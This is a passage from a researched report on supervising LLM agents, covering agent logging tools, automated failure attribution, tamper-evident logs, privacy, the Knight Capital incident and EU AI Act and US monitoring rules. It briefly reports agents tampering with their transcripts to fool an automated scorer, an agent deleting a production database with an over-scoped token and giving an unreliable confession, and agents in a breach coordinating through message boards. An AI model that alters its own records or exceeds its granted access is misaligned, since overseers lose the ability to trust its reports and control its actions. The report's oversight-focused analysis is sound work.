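*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging tools usually record inputs, results and timing, but less often record an agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. A record of permissions would have helped explain the failure at PocketOS, where a token made for managing web addresses authorised the deletion of a database. Tools also often fail to record how work passes between agents. If the refund agent had asked a second agent to find the order, each agent's log could be complete without showing which one had misread "latest".

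### OpenTelemetry and AgentTrace

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring tools support, already provides a common format for traces. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation from start to end. Every span carries its trace's identifier and usually that of the span that started it, so a program can rebuild the order of events even when the steps ran on different machines.

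OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for details such as the model, the token count and the tool an agent called. Without them, an engineer with agents from three suppliers would have to translate between three sets of names. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as under development, so names could change between versions.

Suppliers can use the same name for different events. One might record a tool call when the agent requests it, and another when the tool finishes. If the tool crashes in between, only the first supplier's log will contain the call. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can mean different things, and they propose that tools include an explicit definition of each field.

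AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a logging program that exports to OpenTelemetry. It collects three kinds of record:

- operational records of the agent program's function calls, with their results and duration
- cognitive records of the text sent to and from the model, including any reasoning it makes visible
- contextual records of the agent's dealings with databases, websites and files

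All three carry the same trace identifier, so in the refund example, an engineer could view the model's reasoning at step 3 alongside the database query from step 2.

AgentTrace wraps the agent's functions, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. The wrapper writes one record when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. AlSayyad and colleagues say that this adds little overhead, but they report no experiments testing the claim. The wrapper also stores summaries of inputs and results. A summary such as "two orders found" at step 2 would omit the evidence the engineer needs most.

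If AgentTrace can't export its logs, it writes them to a local file, and a logging fault never stops the agent. This is sensible for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but if an agent can delete a database, it may be safer to delay that action until logging works again.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

An engineer can't quickly read through a run with hundreds of steps, so researchers are trying to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run.

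They usually define the responsible step by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i. Step i is then a candidate if

Z(τᵢ) = 0

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that several steps can meet this condition. In the refund run, correcting step 3 would have prevented the failure. So would correcting step 7, if the agent had responded to the refused payment by rereading the customer's message. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) chooses the earliest error that leads to the failure, which here is step 3. The shop would benefit from fixing both, since an agent that reviews its work after a refused payment can also recover from other mistakes.

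Sometimes none of the agent's steps is at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also searches failed runs for faults in the surrounding program. If that program had cut off the list of orders after the first entry, the agent would never have seen the March order, and an engineer who blamed step 3 would look for the fault in the wrong part of the system.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of automatic failure attribution. It introduces Who&When, a set of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

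Recent methods do much better on errors that researchers have planted. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, describe a small program that learns from labelled failures. It turns the words and character strings in each step into a list of numbers and computes a score from them. For each pair made up of a blamed step and another step from the same run, the training penalty is

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

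where d is the blamed step's score minus the other's. The penalty shrinks as the blamed step pulls ahead. On a new run, the program picks the step with the highest score, and a further program reads only that step to classify the error.

Duan and colleagues compared RecordRoute with two earlier trained methods, ASCon and StepFinder. The percentages show how often each method named exactly the right step.

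| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps per run | RecordRoute | ASCon | StepFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 6,257 | 6 | 88.5% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| TraceElephant (natural errors) | 218 | 27 | 27.1% | 18.8% | 11.0% |

Production failures are natural, so the lower row is the better guide. Part of the drop comes from the second benchmark's longer runs, on which a random guess would be right about once in 27 tries, compared with about once in six on the first. RecordRoute also had far fewer natural failures to learn from, and planted errors may be easier to recognise. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

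Better results may be possible. Duan and colleagues compared RecordRoute with only three language models, all old and fairly small by late 2026. On the other hand, some tests give the method information that an engineer investigating a production failure often wouldn't have. *CoLFA* (2026), for example, supplies the correct answer to the task on Who&When, though not on another benchmark, LongRCA.

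A tool that is right 27% of the time can still save work if its suggestions are quick to check. Suppose finding the cause by hand takes 40 minutes and checking the suggested step takes two. The average time to find the cause becomes 2 + 0.73 × 40, or about 31 minutes. Checking is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 11 minutes (0.27 × 40). But the saving can quickly disappear if the engineer sometimes accepts a wrong suggestion because it sounds right.

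### Why repeating the run settles little

The definition of a responsible step suggests a test, which is to correct the step and run the agent again. This often works with ordinary software, because the same program usually does the same thing when given the same input, but an agent may take a different path each time, as in OpenAI's replay test.

If the refund agent picks the wrong order in 10% of such runs, one successful rerun is almost no evidence that a repair works. Thirty successful reruns in a row would be fairly convincing, because an unrepaired agent would do that only about 4% of the time.

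The customer's situation has also changed since the failure. She now has £30 in store credit and an email about it, and a rerun on the live system might give her another £30. Wang and colleagues list irreversible actions, outside dependencies and cost as limits on this kind of testing.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by replaying the recorded results instead of calling the real tools. In the refund run, they could give the agent the recorded results of steps 1 and 2, changing only the order of the list. But if the agent then opens order 2096, the recording has no result to return, because the agent didn't open that order in the original run. From then on, they need a test copy of the shop that can respond to new requests.

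Wang and colleagues describe two systems that test a suspected cause of failure by changing part of the agent's run. DoVer changes a suspect message or plan and reruns what follows, while SymTrace keeps everything before the change fixed. Such experiments provide stronger evidence than reading the trace because they show whether the suspected cause affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues found few studies that include them.

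### Why an agent's own account may be wrong

Asking the agent what went wrong would be much easier, but its answer can prove little, as the PocketOS agent's confession showed. Reasoning that the agent wrote during the run is better evidence because it at least existed when the agent acted. Some tools blur this difference. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The result may help an engineer think of explanations, but it is another model's guess.

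Even an honest account written at the time can be wrong, because the agent sees only part of what is happening. Wijk and colleagues give two examples from the Hugging Face attack. The agent that started the main message board apparently believed that many other agents had discovered messaging by themselves at the same time, when they had actually found its messages. Later, after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access, one of them took the resulting error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

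If an investigator had asked that agent what happened, "the server was busy" would have been a sincere but useless answer. The investigator would have found the actual cause in the server's own log.

### Agents as investigators

Companies also use agents to investigate failures in ordinary software. Amazon's Kiro team has described a diagnosis that took under 14 minutes. That would be impressive for a difficult fault, but the figure comes from a company that sells such tools. A single success also doesn't show how often the agent gets the diagnosis wrong.

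Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, found that models tend to confuse correlation with cause. This is a serious weakness when investigating an outage, because many things change at once. Suppose a shop releases a new version and starts a sale at 14:00. The extra customers use up the database's connections, and checkout errors start rising at 14:05. An agent reading the logs might blame the release. If the team rolls back the release and the sale ends soon afterwards, the errors will stop, and the team will wrongly conclude that the release caused them.

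A canary release would help here. If servers running the old version show the same errors during the sale, the new version is probably not to blame. An investigating agent could suggest this comparison and even carry it out, as long as its access was read-only.

Agents seem most useful for the searching part of an investigation. Hugging Face could not have gone through 17,000 events in hours by hand, and Wijk and colleagues say their own investigation would have been impossible in the time available without agents. When agents do the searching, people can concentrate on the few steps that support the conclusion. This works better if the investigating agent must cite the exact step in the trace for each claim, so that a person can look it up without reading a thousand pages.

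It also makes sense to investigate an agent with a different model from the one it runs on, since two copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

All of this depends on an accurate log. OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, not to hide from people, but the effect on an investigation could be the same. Any agent that expects a program to grade its record has a reason to make that record look better.

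The log therefore has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. The agent's program may send new entries to a separate service, but the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete old ones, even with a password it might find. AgentTrace's files are append-only, but that restriction may not hold if the agent runs on the same machine with broad permissions.

Engineers can also make later changes easy to detect. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. The logging service can give entry n the code

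hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the hash function. Each code depends on the one before it, so changing entry 3 changes every code from the third onwards. If the service regularly stores the latest code with another company, anyone can check whether the earlier entries are still the originals.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the service received it. To check that, the investigator needs an independent record, as in reconciliation. The shop can compare the refund agent's trace with the payment service's list of refunds, much as Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with its own server logs.

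Wang and colleagues found that few logging tools combine a record from inside the agent's program with one from outside. An outside record is harder for the agent to influence, but it may show only that some program read a file, not which agent or task was involved. A shared identifier for each run solves much of this problem if the outside system stores it too.

### Privacy and the cost of storage

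The more a trace contains, the more harm it can do if it leaks. The refund agent's full trace would include the customer's name, address, purchases and everything she wrote to the shop. AgentLeak, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, found that private data can pass between agents in the messages they send each other even when the final answer contains none of it.

Storage costs are easy to underestimate because the model receives the whole record again at every step. If every step adds s kilobytes and the log stores the full input each time, a run of k steps takes up

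s × k(k + 1) / 2

If each step adds 20 kilobytes of text and the log saves all the text so far at every step, a run of 50 steps takes about 25 megabytes. At 50,000 runs a day, that is nearly 1.3 terabytes daily. If the log instead stores each piece of text once and refers back to it, the same run takes one megabyte, and the daily total falls to 50 gigabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. OpenTelemetry's conventions advise tools not to record the text of prompts and answers unless the user turns this on. This protects customers, but an engineer with only the times and tool names from the refund run would see that a payment was refused without knowing why. As Wang and colleagues note, nobody can later recover evidence that the log left out.

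A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for a short time and then delete most of it. The shop could store full traces for two weeks. After that, it would keep the full text only for runs that a monitor had flagged, runs with irreversible actions, and a random sample. For other runs, it would keep only a list of steps. The random sample alone would be a weak safeguard because it could easily miss a fault that affected only a few runs.

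The shop can also replace names and order numbers with made-up codes, as long as each order always gets the same code. An engineer could still see that steps 3 to 7 all dealt with the older order, without learning who the customer was. Free text is harder to anonymize, because people mention names, illnesses and addresses in ways that a filter may miss.

Apart from any legal minimum, how long to keep traces should depend on how long failures take to be noticed. A customer who gets the wrong refund will probably complain within days. The faulty tax code described earlier overcharged people for six weeks before anyone noticed, and under a two-week limit the shop would already have deleted the trace of the session that produced it. It would therefore make sense to keep coding agents' traces for as long as their code is in use, and to delete traces of customer conversations much sooner.

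## Legal duties to supervise automated systems

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for at least six months, have people oversee those systems, and report serious incidents. These duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and ordinary coding agents seem to fall outside them. In the United States, brokers have had a legal duty to control their trading software since 2011. That rule predates agents built from language models, but it applies to any software that sends orders to an exchange.

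### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

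Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It needed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The failure had been nine years in the making:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
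3. From July 27, 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. No second technician checked the installation.
4. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
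5. After the opening, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more.
6. While looking for a fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven good servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.
7. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

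Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

Installing the code in stages, as in a canary release, probably couldn't have exposed the fault, because the orders that set the flag only started arriving on August 1. The attempted fix, a rollback, failed because the old version was not safe with the new orders. A team that wants to rely on rollback has to test the old version against the inputs it would now receive.

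Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up when the market opened, but the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. The loss came to about $10 million for each minute of trading, so disconnecting SMARS before diagnosing the fault would have been far cheaper.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, though the SEC gave them until November for some requirements.

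The rule requires controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market:

- Credit and capital limits apply to the combined orders of each customer and of the broker itself. If a customer with a $1 million limit already has $950,000 of orders outstanding, the broker's system should reject another order for $100,000.
- Price and size limits apply to single orders and to orders over a short period. They should catch an offer to pay $200 for a $20 share.
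- A check for duplicates should catch a program that sends the same order again and again.

Brokers also need controls for compliance with other trading rules. They must describe their controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened, and it would not have stopped orders at ordinary prices anyway. As with the shop agent that cut prices by 10% a day, the harm came from the total. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a simple control the SEC suggests, would have shown this.

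An enforced capital limit would have stopped the trading sooner. The unwanted trades collected in an account that Knight had given a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the $6.65 billion of positions had built up evenly over 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At a hundredth of that pace, it would have taken about 80 seconds. The positions lost about 7% of their value, so Knight would have lost roughly $140,000 on $2 million of them.

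SMARS was dangerous because it was fast and had the authority to trade with Knight's money, even though it could not improvise. An agent with production access needs supervision for the same reasons. The rule has no provision about how software chooses trades, so a broker that let a language model choose them would need the same controls.

However, the case doesn't show that testing and checking were inadequate in principle. The SEC found that a second review of the installation could have averted the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. An agent's mistakes are often harder to reproduce than Power Peg's fault. A limit on orders would have worked against either, since it doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

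### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its supervision duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems that serve as safety parts of certain regulated products or are such products themselves (listed in Annex I), and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes this year's changes. These are the duties that matter most for runtime supervision:

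| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Same |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
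| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | August 2, 2026, formally |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | August 2, 2026, formally |

Article 12 requires a record of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, which is less than a full trace. For the refund agent, a list of steps with times and results might satisfy it, even without the agent's reasoning.

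Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The testers who clicked through Claude Code's prompts apparently lacked this awareness. When the system is stopped, it must halt in a safe state. That may be difficult with an agent, because stopping it halfway through moving customer records can leave some of them in the old database and some in the new one. The provider would have to design for this, for example by making the agent move records in batches that it can complete or undo.

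Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Knight's technology staff had no instruction to suspend use in such a case, and the OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym evaluation continue in June apparently had none either.

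Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must usually report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the deadline depends on when the provider learns of the incident, a provider that monitored nothing might never have to report anything. Article 72 reduces this problem by requiring providers to look for incidents. Reports under Article 73 go to the authorities, not to the people harmed, so the article would not by itself have shortened the delays before some outsiders learned about OpenAI's agents in 2026.

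### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and came into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

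Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, and the Omnibus did not change their start date, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 seem to have little or no practical effect. The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for post-sale monitoring. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, which leaves companies three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

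Many systems will be exempt even after that. If a company has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.) The exemption could matter less for agents than for other products, because their makers replace the underlying models every few months. A new model could reasonably count as a significant change, but a company with an old system will have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

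### Whether an ordinary coding agent is covered

On a plain reading of the Act, an agent like the one at PocketOS, which writes software and can reach a production database, is an AI system but not a high-risk one. It isn't a safety part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, and Annex III doesn't list writing and repairing software. None of the duties in the table would therefore apply to Cursor or PocketOS, even after 2028.

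The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity and water. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A coding agent that edits a power company's website would clearly fall outside this entry. An agent that can change the software controlling the grid is harder to classify, because its purpose may be efficiency but its mistakes could cut off power to a hospital.

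The maker of a general coding agent is unlikely to say that it is meant for high-risk work. A customer who gives it a high-risk purpose anyway can legally become its provider, with the provider's duties. The original maker must then provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Most makers will presumably add that statement to their terms, which would leave the customer with the duties and little help.

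The rules can cover software that an agent leaves running even when they do not cover the agent. If a coding agent builds an AI program that ranks job applicants, that program is high-risk and needs logs and oversight once the rules apply. The faulty tax software described earlier would not need them, because it follows fixed rules and is probably not an AI system.

The Act requires companies that use any AI system to support their staff's understanding of it. But the Omnibus weakened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. The new law names "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes that the bodies assessing high-risk systems use to describe their expertise, and being on that list does not make an agent high-risk.

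### Duties on the makers of the largest models

Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, and the Commission can also designate other models. The models inside the leading coding agents probably qualify, although their makers do not always publish how much computation the training took.

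Under Article 55, these providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development and use
- track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

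These duties cover part of what runtime supervision needs, because a provider can't report incidents without some way of finding out about them. But they apply to the company that makes the model, so they don't require a small business such as PocketOS to limit its agent's passwords or keep a separate backup. It is also unclear how far they cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

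### NIST's work on monitoring

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a report on monitoring AI systems after release, but the report is not binding and doesn't set a standard that a company could follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe its main contribution as documenting the problems. They drew on three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. (They note that a memorandum from the White House budget office does contain requirements for continuous monitoring, but these are for federal agencies.)

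Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. A company could do one kind well and another poorly, like the shop whose checkout ran reliably but overcharged customers.

Workshop participants agreed that monitoring is necessary but agreed on little about how to do it. They said that it is often unclear what to measure and that the tools have no settled standards. One added that it is also unclear what to do once a monitor detects something, which was the difficulty at Knight. AI incident databases each use their own criteria, so their numbers are hard to compare. Methods for identifying which agent carried out an action are still immature.

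### The case for mandatory duties

The best argument for a legal duty is that the company running the software doesn't always bear the harm from its failures. Knight bore most of the harm from its own failure, losing $460 million, so it already had a strong financial reason to install a working limit. But much of the harm from OpenAI's evaluation fell on Hugging Face. When others bear the harm, a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on supervision, and a fine or a duty to stop can correct this.

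Competition strengthens the argument for a legal duty. Rao and colleagues list the balance between competitive pressure and necessary oversight among the barriers to monitoring. A company that pauses a release for a week to investigate an alert may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires both to pause, investigating no longer puts the first company at a disadvantage.

A legal duty can also make it easier for an employee to decide to shut a system down. When the law requires that use stop, a manager can hardly object afterwards.

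Companies have to create records before they know they will need them, and they have little reason to share those records. That is why outsiders could not settle whether AI caused more of Amazon's outages than people did. If the law required logs and incident reports, regulators could examine them, though the public might still see very little.

### Costs and compliance on paper

Compliance costs fall most heavily on small firms because many of them are fixed. In a hypothetical case where monitoring, log storage and paperwork cost €60,000 a year, a company with €600,000 in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with €600 million would spend 0.01%. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union accept that compliance weighs more on small firms. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality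 management to their size. It also lowers the maximum fines for somewhat larger firms.

However, a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. PocketOS was small, but rental firms and their customers depended on it. Exempting all small firms would leave out many of the companies least able to supervise an agent well. They would benefit more from a rule requiring agent makers and hosting services to supply safe defaults, such as the delay Railway applied to deletions for everyone. Thousands of small customers would then get a safeguard that one company paid to build, without having to write a compliance plan.

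A more serious objection is that a duty to supervise can produce documents instead of supervision. Knight is good evidence for this. The Market Access Rule had applied for over a year, and Knight's assessment had concluded that the company complied. But the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was not what the rule required.

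Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in 45 minutes, so the penalty probably added little to its reasons for being careful. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, which may have been more useful. Still, one failure can't show that the rule doesn't work, because the orders that other brokers' controls blocked did not make the news.

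The AI Act could fail in a similar way. A company might appoint a trained overseer and give her a stop button, but send her more alerts than she could check, and its documents would still appear to be in order. The required logs would not help much if nobody read them.

Fixing technical details in law is also risky while methods are changing. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The Market Access Rule avoids much of this problem by stating what a control must prevent and leaving the method to the broker. However, its "reasonably designed" standard is vague, and a firm can persuade itself that almost anything qualifies.

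A requirement that an inspector can test would reduce both problems, and a company could not meet it with a well-written policy alone. The inspector could send orders worth more than the capital limit to a copy of a broker's system and see whether the system rejects them. At a company with a coding agent, the inspector could use the agent's credentials to try to delete a copy of the production database, then ask the company to restore it. The inspector could also start a harmless but forbidden action and measure how long the staff take to stop it.

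Such a duty would also have to apply to the right companies. The Market Access Rule applies to brokers with market access, and a similar rule for agents could apply to anyone whose agent can change or delete data that other people rely on. It would have covered PocketOS, whereas the AI Act does not. But it would also cover a club secretary whose agent updates a list of members, so it would need a threshold, perhaps based on how many people would be affected or how hard the damage would be to undo. Below the threshold, safe defaults from the supplier would probably do more good than a legal duty on the user.
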